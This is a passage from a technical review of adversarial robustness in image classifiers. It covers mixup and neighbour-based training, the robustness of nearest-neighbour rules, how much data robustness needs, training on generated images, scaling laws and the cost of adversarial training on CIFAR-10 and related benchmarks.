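When k is 1 this is ordinary mixup, and a larger k makes the partners closer. Each example must have a different partner, which forces some pairs to cross between classes. Suppose cats and dogs form two well-separated clusters, and one set has 17 cats and 15 dogs while the other has 14 cats and 18 dogs. The best matching pairs 14 cats with cats and 15 dogs with dogs, and the three remaining cats with dogs. If each image were simply paired with its nearest neighbour, no pair would cross, and training would provide no information about the space between the clusters.

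The benefit depends heavily on the data. With very thorough mixing on an artificial spiral dataset, ordinary mixup reached 59.6% accuracy, while k = 16 reached 99.8%. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy rose only from 95.65% to 95.82%. Greenewald and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance is less informative in high dimensions, but matching features instead of pixels did not solve the problem.

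They also tested robustness, but only against FGSM. They avoided PGD because it is so much more effective that improvements would seem less relevant in practice. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 and the average squared distance from a mixture to the nearer of its two originals, measured with α = 1.

| k | Squared distance | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280.3 | 48.61% |
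| 2 | 276.8 | 57.25% |
| 4 | 240.6 | 54.80% |
| 8 | 199.5 | 50.32% |

Accuracy jumped at k = 2, where the mixtures were only about 1% closer, and then fell as they became much closer. On MNIST, under the largest attack, accuracy was 77.14% for ordinary mixup and 69.33% for k = 8. If closer partners made the network more robust, accuracy should have kept rising with k, so something other than nearness probably explains the gain at k = 2. That gain is also weak evidence of robustness, because mixup's own gains against FGSM mostly vanish under PGD.

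Manifold intrusion may also be rarer in practice than the theory suggests. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) used a ResNet-18's features on CIFAR-100 to measure the distance from mixtures to the nearest example of any class not in the mixture. The average squared distance was between 0.45 and 0.47 for all five mixing methods tested, including plain mixup. This is probably because real images occupy a tiny part of the feature space, so most mixtures land in the empty space between classes. If so, restricting which examples can be mixed prevents few conflicts.

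Other researchers have changed what gets mixed. *Patch-level Neighborhood Interpolation* (2019) combines small patches of an image with similar patches from other images in the batch, so two images can be neighbours in one region and unrelated elsewhere. *Adversarial Adaptive Neighborhood with Feature Importance-Aware Convex Interpolation* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) instead combines correctly classified examples from different classes. Its method, FeaCP, gives each feature its own mixing weight according to the feature's importance. A single shared weight would restrict mixtures of two examples to a line, but separate weights can reach any point in the box that has the two examples at opposite corners. This gives the search for adversarial examples more room while keeping it between real data.

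Li and colleagues argue that the path between two well-separated examples crosses the decision boundary where data are sparse and adversarial examples are common. They use the examples found there to fine-tune a trained network instead of retraining it from scratch, and report competitive results on several datasets. However, an attacker can search in other directions and may find a boundary much closer to the original image.

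### Preserving distances in the network's output

Neighbours can also shape training without being mixed. Wei and colleagues add a penalty, local structure preserving regularisation (LSP), when the distances from an image to its neighbours change their proportions on the way through the network. For an image x with neighbours x₁ to xₘ, they compute each neighbour's share of the total distance:

pᵢ = ‖g(x) − g(xᵢ)‖ / Σⱼ ‖g(x) − g(xⱼ)‖

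Here g is a separate network, trained beforehand without labels, whose features stand in for the input space. The share qᵢ has the same formula, with the output scores of the classifier f in place of g. If P and Q are the two lists of shares, the training loss is

L(f(x), y) + c · D(P, Q)

where D measures the squared difference between the lists and c is a weight. Wei and colleagues used eight neighbours and c = 1.

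Suppose three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3, so their shares of the total distance are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the classifier places them at distances 10, 20 and 30, the shares are the same and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore keeps the nearest neighbour relatively near but doesn't limit how far the outputs spread. A classifier's output can change ten times as fast in every direction without changing the shares. This weakens Wei and colleagues' theoretical argument that, with extremely dense data, the penalty would limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, which would guarantee some robustness.

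The first test of LSP used a ResNet-18 without adversarial training. The perturbation budget was 2/255, because none of the methods could be expected to withstand the usual 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Carlini–Wagner | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.56% | 3.68% | 6.26% | 2.44% |
| Mixup | 94.96% | 47.78% | 12.23% | 0.17% |
| LSP | 94.22% | 62.53% | 28.00% | 15.11% |

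LSP was the most robust under every attack, but the fall from 62.53% to 15.11% shows how much the weaker attacks overstate its robustness. The result also varies between experiments. In a separate comparison of ways to measure D, the same squared difference gave 15.87% under PGD instead of 28.00%.

When Wei and colleagues replaced the neighbours with random training images as a control, accuracy under PGD was 21.26%. About two-thirds of the gain over ordinary training therefore came from preserving distances in general, and the rest from choosing neighbours. Accuracy also rose with the number of neighbours, from 12.94% with two to 28.00% with eight and 30.14% with 32.

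For adversarial training, they changed the penalty to compare distances among clean images with distances among their adversarial copies. An attack should then move a whole neighbourhood together without scrambling it. The network's own features supply the distances, and a stored table of features, updated at every step, makes the neighbour search fast. At the usual budget of 8/255, the combination had the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack on all four datasets:

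| Dataset | PGD training | TRADES | PGD training with LSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.15% | 48.99% | 49.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.04% | 23.62% | 24.55% |
| SVHN | 49.50% | 53.15% | 53.90% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.92% | 16.90% | 17.63% |

Clean accuracy also rose on all four datasets compared with PGD training, for example from 83.60% to 84.74% on CIFAR-10. The advantage was larger with less data. When Wei and colleagues trained on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 35.18% with LSP and 27.26% without it. This fits their view that relations between examples can partly make up for missing examples. On a wide network with the full training set, the method reached 88.31% clean and 57.21% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy was similar to the 57.50% that Rebuffi and colleagues obtained with CutMix and weight averaging on a different wide network. The penalty made each adversarial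 training step take about 10% longer.

### Pushing away neighbours of other classes

LSP ignores the neighbours' labels, whereas *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) uses only neighbours from other classes. In an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples, Singh and colleagues found that a digit's closest neighbours from other classes nearly all belonged to one class. For a 5, for example, they were mainly 8s. An attacker could exploit this closeness, so the researchers aimed to remove whatever an example has in common with its nearest neighbour from another class.

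For each batch, their method creates PGD examples and computes the output scores z of every image. It then finds the nearest scores r from another class in the same batch, subtracts part of z, and computes the loss on what is left. Clean images go through the same correction. The standard way to remove a fraction s of z's component along r is

z − s · (⟨z, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) · r

where ⟨z, r⟩ is the sum of the products of matching scores. But the formula that Singh and colleagues give is

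z − s · (⟨z, r⟩ / ‖z‖²) · z

This formula subtracts a multiple of z from z itself, so it can only scale all the scores by the same factor. For example, with z = (4, 2), r = (2, 4) and s = 1, the standard formula gives (2.4, −1.2), which has no component left along r. This formula gives (0.8, 0.4), which points in the same direction as z. Singh and colleagues set s to 0.001, which gives (3.9968, 1.9984), almost exactly the original scores.

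Their theoretical argument has the same problem. They prove that the correction shrinks the last layer of the network, so its output changes less when the input does. But, as in the linear example for boundary thickness, scaling all the scores equally doesn't change the perturbation an attacker needs. Unless the code differs from the formula, the method hardly pushes rivals apart. This fits the experiments, where accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82% as s varied from 0.0001 to 0.1.

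Singh and colleagues added the correction to MART, a variant of TRADES that gives extra weight to misclassified examples. On a ResNet-18, the results were as follows:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.76% | 49.37% | 24.71% | 49.51% |
| MART | 54.02% | 47.49% | 25.13% | 44.98% |
| MART with projection removal | 54.82% | 49.14% | 26.31% | 48.35% |

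The full method had the highest AutoAttack score in the comparison on CIFAR-100, but scored below TRADES on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It improved on MART throughout, including by 1.65 points on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The correction changes the scores very little, so these gains may come from other differences in training, such as the extra loss on clean images, or from variation between runs.

### Fitting the budget or weight to each example

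Adversarial training normally uses one budget for every image, which can lead to contradictions. Suppose two training images of different classes differ by at most 12 brightness steps in every pixel. With a budget of 8, an image halfway between them is within reach of both, and training demands both labels for it. The contradiction disappears if each image has its own budget

εᵢ = min(ε, dᵢ / 2)

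where dᵢ is the distance to the closest training example of another class, measured as the largest difference in any pixel. In the example, both budgets would be 6 or less.

Some methods adapt training to the current model's behaviour rather than to distances in the data. *SCAAT* (2023) varies how much of each image an attack may change, starting with the parts that matter least to the model's answer. Every image begins with the same share, and after a warm-up period its share goes down by a fixed step if the perturbed image fools the model and up if it does not. *SCAAT* aims to make a network's decisions easier to interpret, so it demonstrates the technique more than it provides evidence about robustness.

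Singh and colleagues also describe DWL-SAT, which changes each example's weight instead of its budget. It runs an attack to estimate each image's distance from the decision boundary, gives exponentially more weight to images close to the boundary, and uses these weights in a TRADES-like loss. In the results they collected, DWL-SAT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.90% on CIFAR-10, 23.90% on CIFAR-100 and 46.10% on SVHN. TRADES, which weights all examples equally, scored higher on all three. The figures come from different publications, so small gaps may reflect differences in training.

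A plausible reason why extra weight on vulnerable images doesn't help more is that images close to the boundary are often hard to classify, and adversarial training already gives hard images too much influence, as Lee and colleagues found in their 2026 study of hard examples. MART, which emphasises misclassified examples, shows signs of a similar problem. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it scored higher than TRADES under PGD but lower under AutoAttack.

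### When a nearest-neighbour rule is robust

The distance between classes also determines whether a robust classifier is possible. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN) has no parameters to train. It stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example by Euclidean distance. Hagai and Weiss used 1-NN to show that robustness can follow from the geometry of the data alone.

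Suppose a 1-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifier is given a test image whose closest training image of the same class is at distance 5 and whose closest training image of another class is at distance 9. A perturbation of length less than 2 leaves the first less than 7 away and the second more than 7 away, so the prediction stays the same. In general, 1-NN withstands any perturbation shorter than half the difference between the two distances. A training image is at distance 0 from itself, so 1-NN classifies it correctly under any perturbation shorter than half its distance to the nearest training image of another class. If the classes lie more than 2ε apart, 1-NN classifies every training image correctly under every perturbation of length up to ε.

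The usual budget limits each pixel value separately, but the argument carries over. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

so a distance of more than 3.48 between the classes is enough. In the experiments on the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, 1-NN had 100% robust accuracy on the training images for every pair. This suggests that images of different classes are rarely close enough for the allowed regions to overlap, so capping the budget of each image would change little on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On Fashion-MNIST, with a much larger budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the average was 96.0%. The classes there must sometimes be closer together than the guarantee requires.

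Hagai and Weiss compared 1-NN with ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES, once with recommended settings and once with the best of 600 settings for each pair of classes. They tested both the usual pixel budget and one that allows any perturbation of length up to 1.74.

| Average over 45 pairs | Clean, test | 8/255 per pixel, training | 8/255 per pixel, test | Length 1.74, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
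| 1-NN | 75.11% | 100.0% | 58.76% | 52.96% |
| TRADES, recommended | 95.24% | 61.60% | 58.51% | 14.07% |
| TRADES, tuned | 92.71% | 74.64% | 73.36% | 27.87% |

1-NN, which involves no robust training, matched TRADES with recommended settings on unseen images, under the perturbation budget that TRADES trains for. With tuning, TRADES was almost 15 points ahead. On pairs of MNIST digits, the tuned networks had 97.09% robust accuracy on test images, compared with 79.40% for 1-NN.

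The last column favours 1-NN, but Hagai and Weiss understate the change in budget when they call it slight. The new budget allows every perturbation that the pixel budget does, and also many that concentrate a large change on a few pixels. Its length limit is about three and a half times RobustBench's usual 0.5. They found the same pattern with 69 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. Almost all were less robust than 1-NN to perturbations limited by length, although training had made them much more robust under the pixel budget. The comparison is otherwise fair to the networks, and perhaps generous, because Hagai and Weiss could compute the robust accuracy of 1-NN exactly, but for the networks they relied on an attack that may have missed some adversarial examples.

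### Does the argument reach unseen images?

For test images, the guarantee holds only as the number of training examples goes to infinity. Each test image then has a training example of its own class very close to it, and is as safe as a training image. With limited data, the nearest example of the right class may be no closer than the nearest example of a wrong class. This was true of a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images before any attack. The attack lowered 1-NN's accuracy by another 16 points, less than the 19 points that the tuned TRADES networks lost, so 1-NN's main weakness on new images is its error rate without an attack.

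More data would reduce this error only slowly. If the data vary in d independent directions, the typical distance to the nearest example shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples. Halving the distance takes 2ᵈ times as many examples, or about 1,000 times as many for d = 10 and a million for d = 20. Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, but probably still too many for this to be practical.

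More data can make a nearest-neighbour classifier less robust if the classes overlap. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) studied regions where similar inputs can have either label. Suppose 90% of the examples in a region are positive. As the data grow, every point in the region has negative examples closer to it, so an attacker needs a smaller perturbation to reach one. Wang and colleagues prove that the perturbation 1-NN can withstand there shrinks to zero, even though its clean accuracy can stay high. The same happens if the classifier takes a vote among any fixed number of neighbours.

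*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for models that predict a number. A model that fits every training value exactly also fits the random errors in those values. An attacker can then move an input to whichever training point within reach has the largest error, which unavoidably increases the model's prediction error. Allowing the model to miss each training value by a small amount reduces this increase.

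A vote among many neighbours averages out stray labels. Wang and colleagues prove that the vote becomes as robust as the best possible classifier for the data if the number of neighbours k grows in proportion to √(d · n · log n), where d here is the number of input values and n is the number of training points. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, this expression is about 41,000. The constant factor is unknown, but a vote among most of the training set would be useless with ten classes. Wang and colleagues also consider such values of k too high for practical use.

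One proposal is to clean the training set and keep using a single neighbour. The algorithm first marks some examples as trusted. In the experiments, at least 95% of a trusted example's neighbours had to share its label, and the confident predictions for all training points within a distance r had to match that label too. The algorithm then keeps the largest set that includes all trusted examples and has no two examples of different classes within r of each other. This creates the separation that the geometric argument needs, but it discards data.

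Wang and colleagues compared 1-NN on the cleaned set with plain 1-NN and with versions that also stored adversarial copies of the training examples. Under white-box attacks, the cleaned set gave the highest accuracy at every attack size on an artificial dataset with two input values and on a shellfish dataset with seven measurements. On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, with 784 pixels and only 2,000 training examples, it was slightly less accurate than the others under small attacks and more accurate under large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to how densely the data fill the space.

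Hagai and Weiss don't recommend classifying images with 1-NN on pixels, but suggest looking for a feature space where it would be more accurate and still robust. *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples* follows a similar idea. The method finds the training examples whose features are closest to those of a new input, replaces the input's features with a weighted average of theirs, and classifies the average. The final classifier therefore only receives points that lie between real examples.

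The geometric guarantee does not carry over to features automatically, because the attacker changes pixels. Suppose a perturbation of length η can move the features by at most K · η. If the nearest wrong example is farther away than the nearest correct one by a margin of δ in feature space, the answer is safe only for perturbations shorter than

δ / (2K)

K can be very large for a network with ordinary training, which is why tiny changes to the pixels can fool it. Better features may increase δ, but the network that computes them must also have a small K, which is much the same problem that adversarial training is meant to solve.

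## How much more data does robustness need, and can it be generated?

Robust classifiers can need far more training examples than ordinary ones, and on small images, generated examples can supply much of the extra data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, noticed this shortage of data on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all the perturbed training images but only 47% of the perturbed test images, a gap of about 50 points. On MNIST, the gap was small. To find out whether better training methods could close such gaps, they studied an artificial problem simple enough for proofs.

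### The Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model, each of two classes is a cloud of points around its own centre. An input with d values and label y, which is 1 or −1, has the form

x = y · θ + σ · g

where θ is the centre of the positive class, g is random noise with variance 1 in every coordinate, and σ sets the width of the clouds. The length of θ is √d, so its values have a typical size of 1. The width σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

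A simple learner averages yᵢxᵢ over the n training examples and uses the result, w, as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights equal θ plus random errors of typical size σ/√n. On an ordinary input, the errors mostly cancel across the coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. An attacker prevents this cancellation by shifting each input coordinate according to the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Large random errors increase this sum whatever their sign.

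For example, let d be 3,072, let every value of θ be 1 or −1, and let σ be 4 and ε be 0.5. With one training example, the score for the correct class averages 3,072 and typically varies by about 900, so the clean error is far below 1%. But the average size of the weights is about 3.3, and an attack lowers the score by

0.5 × 3.3 × 3,072 ≈ 5,070

which makes the classifier wrong on about 98% of inputs. With eight training examples, the average size of the weights falls to about 1.4. The attack then lowers the score by only about 2,150, the typical variation shrinks to about 380, and the robust error is about 1%.

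The attack stops working once the errors in the weights, σ/√n, are small compared with 1/ε. The number of examples must therefore grow with ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d when the clouds are as wide as the model allows. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, for budgets from about d^(−1/4)/4 up to 1/4. They also prove that with fewer than a constant times

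ε²√d / log d

examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which a classifier can match by always giving the same answer. No training method or network design can get around this bound.

For a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring the logarithm. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, √d is about 55. This figure is not an estimate for real photographs, because the constants are unknown and photographs don't form two Gaussian clouds.

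The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every input value is 1 or −1, and each class has a typical pattern from which some values randomly differ. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to 1 or −1 erases small perturbations, so it needs no more data to be robust than for ordinary learning. Rounding doesn't work this well for colour photographs, but MNIST digits are mostly black and white. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding layer was enough to give nearly the best robustness known at the time on MNIST against perturbations of up to 0.1.

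### What kind of extra data helps?

The extra examples don't all need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. The accuracy part depends on labels, but the stability part, like the second term of the TRADES loss, does not. They prove that robust learning in the Gaussian model can be almost as easy as ordinary learning if there is enough unlabelled data.

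More data doesn't always narrow the gap in clean error between a robust model and an ordinary one. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove for simple Gaussian and binary data that this gap can widen before it shrinks. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) adds that more data can even increase a robust model's clean error. Both results are consistent with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, which concerns error under attack. In the image experiments with generated data, clean and robust accuracy mostly rose together.

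### How each method changes the dataset

The methods in the earlier sections enlarge a dataset in very different ways. The table starts from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

| Method | Images in storage | What the network trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Ten stored adversarial copies | 550,000 | The same 11 versions of each image |
| Adversarial training, 200 passes | 50,000 | 10 million perturbed images, each used once |
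| Mixup | 50,000 | Mixtures from 2.5 billion ordered pairs |
| 50 million generated images | 50.05 million | New images and the originals |

With 50,000 training images, mixup can choose from 2.5 billion pairs and blend each pair with any mixing weight. A run of 400 passes draws about 20 million mixtures, so it uses less than 1% of the pairs. But the mixtures contain little that is new, because each one combines two images already in the training set.

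Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They took 10,000 images from each of several sources and found each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same source, using distance in the features of Inception, an image classifier. For an ideal source, a third of the neighbours would come from each set. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a wide 28-layer network after training with a million images from the source, compared with 54.44% without those images.

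| Source | Neighbour in training set | In test set | In same source | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | – |
| Blurry random images | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 60.73% |

Gowal and colleagues suggest that mixup helps so little because its images stay too close to the training set. Their measurement of closeness is rough, and a mixture of training images unsurprisingly resembles one of them. But it shows why the number of possible mixtures is a poor guide to how much a network can learn from them.

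### Generating a million images

DDPM is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Gowal and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Train the diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Generate a million images and give each one the label that the ordinary classifier predicts.
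3. Train a new network with TRADES on batches that combine original and generated images.

The ordinary classifier isn't robust, but it only has to label unperturbed images, and it was 95.68% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. Even when trained with labels from a much less accurate classifier (74.47%), the 28-layer network reached 58.15% robust accuracy.

A generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs has no additional information about the world. It adds an estimate of how images vary between and beyond those photographs, and even a poor estimate can help. Gowal and colleagues made the blurry images in the table by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampling from it. Training worked best when 80% of each batch was real, with a gain of 0.93 points. Robust accuracy fell when less than half of the batch was real. By contrast, training on a million DDPM images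 alone worked better than training on the 50,000 real ones alone.

More realistic generated images don't always lead to better robustness. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that the Inception network extracts from generated and real images. Lower scores mean a closer match. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15) but gave lower robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues point to signs that StyleGAN2 had memorised some of its training images.

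Their gains on other datasets ranged from about 5 points on Tiny ImageNet to 0.86 points on ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet result is less impressive than it looks, because its generator was trained on the much larger ImageNet.

### From one million images to 50 million

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and kept almost the same training method. EDM generates images of a requested class, so each image comes with a label. To build a set of one million images, they generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the highest-scoring 20% of each class. For larger sets, they kept every image. The largest had 50 million images, a thousand times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set.

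All the results below are for the same wide network with 70 layers.

| Year | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 1 million | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 2023 | 5 million | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Five million images from EDM were more useful than 100 million from DDPM. Before generated data, extra training images had to be real photographs. The same network had reached 65.87% with extra images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, but the collection's creators withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. By the end of 2021, generated images were giving better results than the collection had.

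### Is the gain from data, training or network size?

The runs with more images also trained for longer, so the table above doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Wang and colleagues ran other experiments that come closer to isolating it. They counted every 50,000 training images as one pass, regardless of how many images were available.

| Change | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
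| No generated images to 1 million, 400 passes | 54.37% | 63.35% |
| 1 million to 50 million, 400 passes | 63.35% | 64.53% |
| 400 to 2,400 passes, 20 million images | 63.69% | 67.31% |
| 28 to 70 layers, 50 million images | 67.17% | 70.69% |

The first three rows are for the 28-layer network. In the last row, the larger network is also wider and trained for 2,000 passes instead of 1,600, so not all of the gain comes from its size.

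The first million generated images made the largest difference and also ended robust overfitting. Without generated images, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 54.37% to 45.29% by the end of training, whereas with a million it did not fall. Going from one million to 50 million added only 1.2 points at the same training length. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the network's limited capacity. Another, simpler reason is that training draws only about 16 million generated images in 400 passes, so most of the 50 million go unused.

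Longer training helps only when there is enough data. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 passes over the training data lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. The rise in robust accuracy therefore can't be credited to more data or more computing alone.

Image quality also affects robustness. EDM produces worse images when it removes the noise in fewer steps. With a million images from five steps, the FID was 35.54 and robust accuracy was 57.78%. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.48 and raised accuracy to 62.81%, and 20 steps gave 1.82 and 63.35%. Poor images therefore reduce accuracy substantially, but improving good images further helps only a little. Specifying a class when generating images also helped, since images made without one gave 62.45% at 20 steps.

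With a million generated images, neither CutMix nor any of the four other schemes did better than ordinary crops and flips. CutMix gave 62.81%, compared with 63.35% for crops and flips. This fits the view that CutMix works mainly by delaying robust overfitting, which generated images already prevent.

The balance between data and model size may differ on larger images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) contrasts the CIFAR-10 records, which came from more data, with strong ImageNet results from larger networks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

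### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for a formula that predicts robustness from network size, data and image quality. They trained wide networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on five to 100 million images from generators with FID scores between 1.65 and 35.54. The networks saw nearly every image only once. One of their formulas for the loss is

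loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, a and b are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that remains even with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E depend on the FID, so poor images make additional data less useful and also raise the final loss. The formula correctly predicted the results for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it, although it fitted the worst images poorly and they needed a more complex version for those.

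The formula shows how to divide computing between the network and the dataset. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times as much computing, each should be about three times as large. With the worst images, a simpler fit suggested making the network about five times as large and the dataset only about twice as large.

By this standard, the record network of 2023 was too large for its training data. With the same amount of computing, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network (79 million parameters instead of 267 million) on more images and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then trained a larger network on 500 million samples, including 300 million different generated images, and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. About 0.9 points of the 3-point gain in robust accuracy therefore needed no extra computing, and the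 other 2.1 came from a larger network, more data and more computing together.

### A ceiling near 90%

With perfect images and unlimited computing, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends about a billion times beyond the largest training run. The prediction assumes the same kind of network and training method, and a better method could change the curve.

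Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether people would do better. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team classified those altered images, as did GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model. Assuming people would classify all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

One explanation is that some attacks change what the picture shows. The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants, or one confident participant, gave it the original label. They found 727 invalid images. Some no longer showed a clear object, and others seemed to show an object of the wrong class, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. Strictly, these aren't adversarial examples, because the correct answer has changed. Leaving them out raises the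 network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

The match between the two ceilings is suggestive but not strong evidence. The human figure comes from three people who knew the project, and the attack targeted the network, not them. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these tiny images, so the attack didn't cause all of their mistakes. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that 100% is the right target at a budget of 8/255.

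### The record since 2024

The 73.71% network still leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking as of April 2026. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, so it ranks second. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where the 50-million-image network from 2023 leads with 42.66% and MeanSparse drops from 44.78% to 42.25%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 ranking, none published after 2024.

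Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use a diffusion model's internal features as well as the images it generates. During adversarial training, they add a little noise to each clean image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model, and record the features. The classifier receives the adversarial version of the image, and an additional loss term trains it to produce features that point in the same direction as the recorded ones, after a small network translates between the two. The diffusion model isn't needed after training.

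| Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without diffusion features | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, 34 layers | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| Wide, 28 layers | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| Wide, 28 layers | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |

A vision transformer is a newer network design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The gain was largest without generated images, which suggests that the features and the images provide some of the same information. With 20 million images, the gain fell to 0.55 points, which is still well above the 0.03-point variation between runs. The best network remains below the 2024 record.

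On ImageNet, four million generated images raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and adding the diffusion features raised it to 56.42%. The gain from the generated images was much larger than Gowal and colleagues found in 2021, but both the generator and the classifier were newer, and the classifier had already been trained on a large outside collection of images.

Huang and colleagues also question whether image quality is the main reason that generated data help. They found that a network trained with generated CIFAR-10 images needed 11 independent directions in its features to classify accurately, instead of 14, and they cite earlier evidence that such images are easier to classify than real ones. They leave open the possibility that generated data help partly because they are easier and more uniform. However, the sharp drop in accuracy with five-step images shows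 that quality matters at least up to a point.

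## What does it cost in training time and ordinary accuracy?

Most of the extra computing goes into attacking the network during training. An ordinary update needs one pass, which is a run forward through the network and a gradient calculation back through it. A PGD attack with K steps needs K more, so Shafahi, Xu and colleagues put the total at about K + 1 passes in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). By this count, training takes eight times as much computing with seven steps and eleven times as much with ten. They report a slightly lower ratio for a wide network on CIFAR-10: 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD, or 6.9 times as long. This is probably because an attack step needs no gradient for the parameters.

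Mixing two CIFAR-10 images takes a few thousand multiplications, while a pass through a ResNet-18 takes more than a billion, so mixup adds almost no computation. Finding neighbours by comparing the pixels of every pair of the 50,000 training images takes about 4 trillion multiplications, roughly a twentieth of what a ResNet-18 needs for one epoch (one run through the training set). This search runs only once, but the work grows with the square of the number of images. A search in the network's own features must continue throughout training. Such a search and Wei and colleagues' penalty together added about 10% to each adversarial training step.

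The table shows these costs for CIFAR-10. The memory figures and times come from *FastAT Benchmark*, in which Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each of about 20 methods. They did not time ordinary training, mixing or neighbour searches. The storage figures assume uncompressed images and 512 features per image.

| Method | Passes per update | Extra stored data | Peak GPU memory | Training time |
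|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | None | – | – |
| Mixup or CutMix | 1 | None | – | – |
| Ten stored adversarial copies | 1, plus the attacks beforehand | 1.5 GB | – | – |
| Pixel neighbours, found once | 1, plus the search beforehand | About 2 MB | – | – |
| PGD with feature neighbours | K + 1, about 10% slower | About 100 MB | – | – |
| PGD with 50 million generated images | K + 1 | About 150 GB | – | – |
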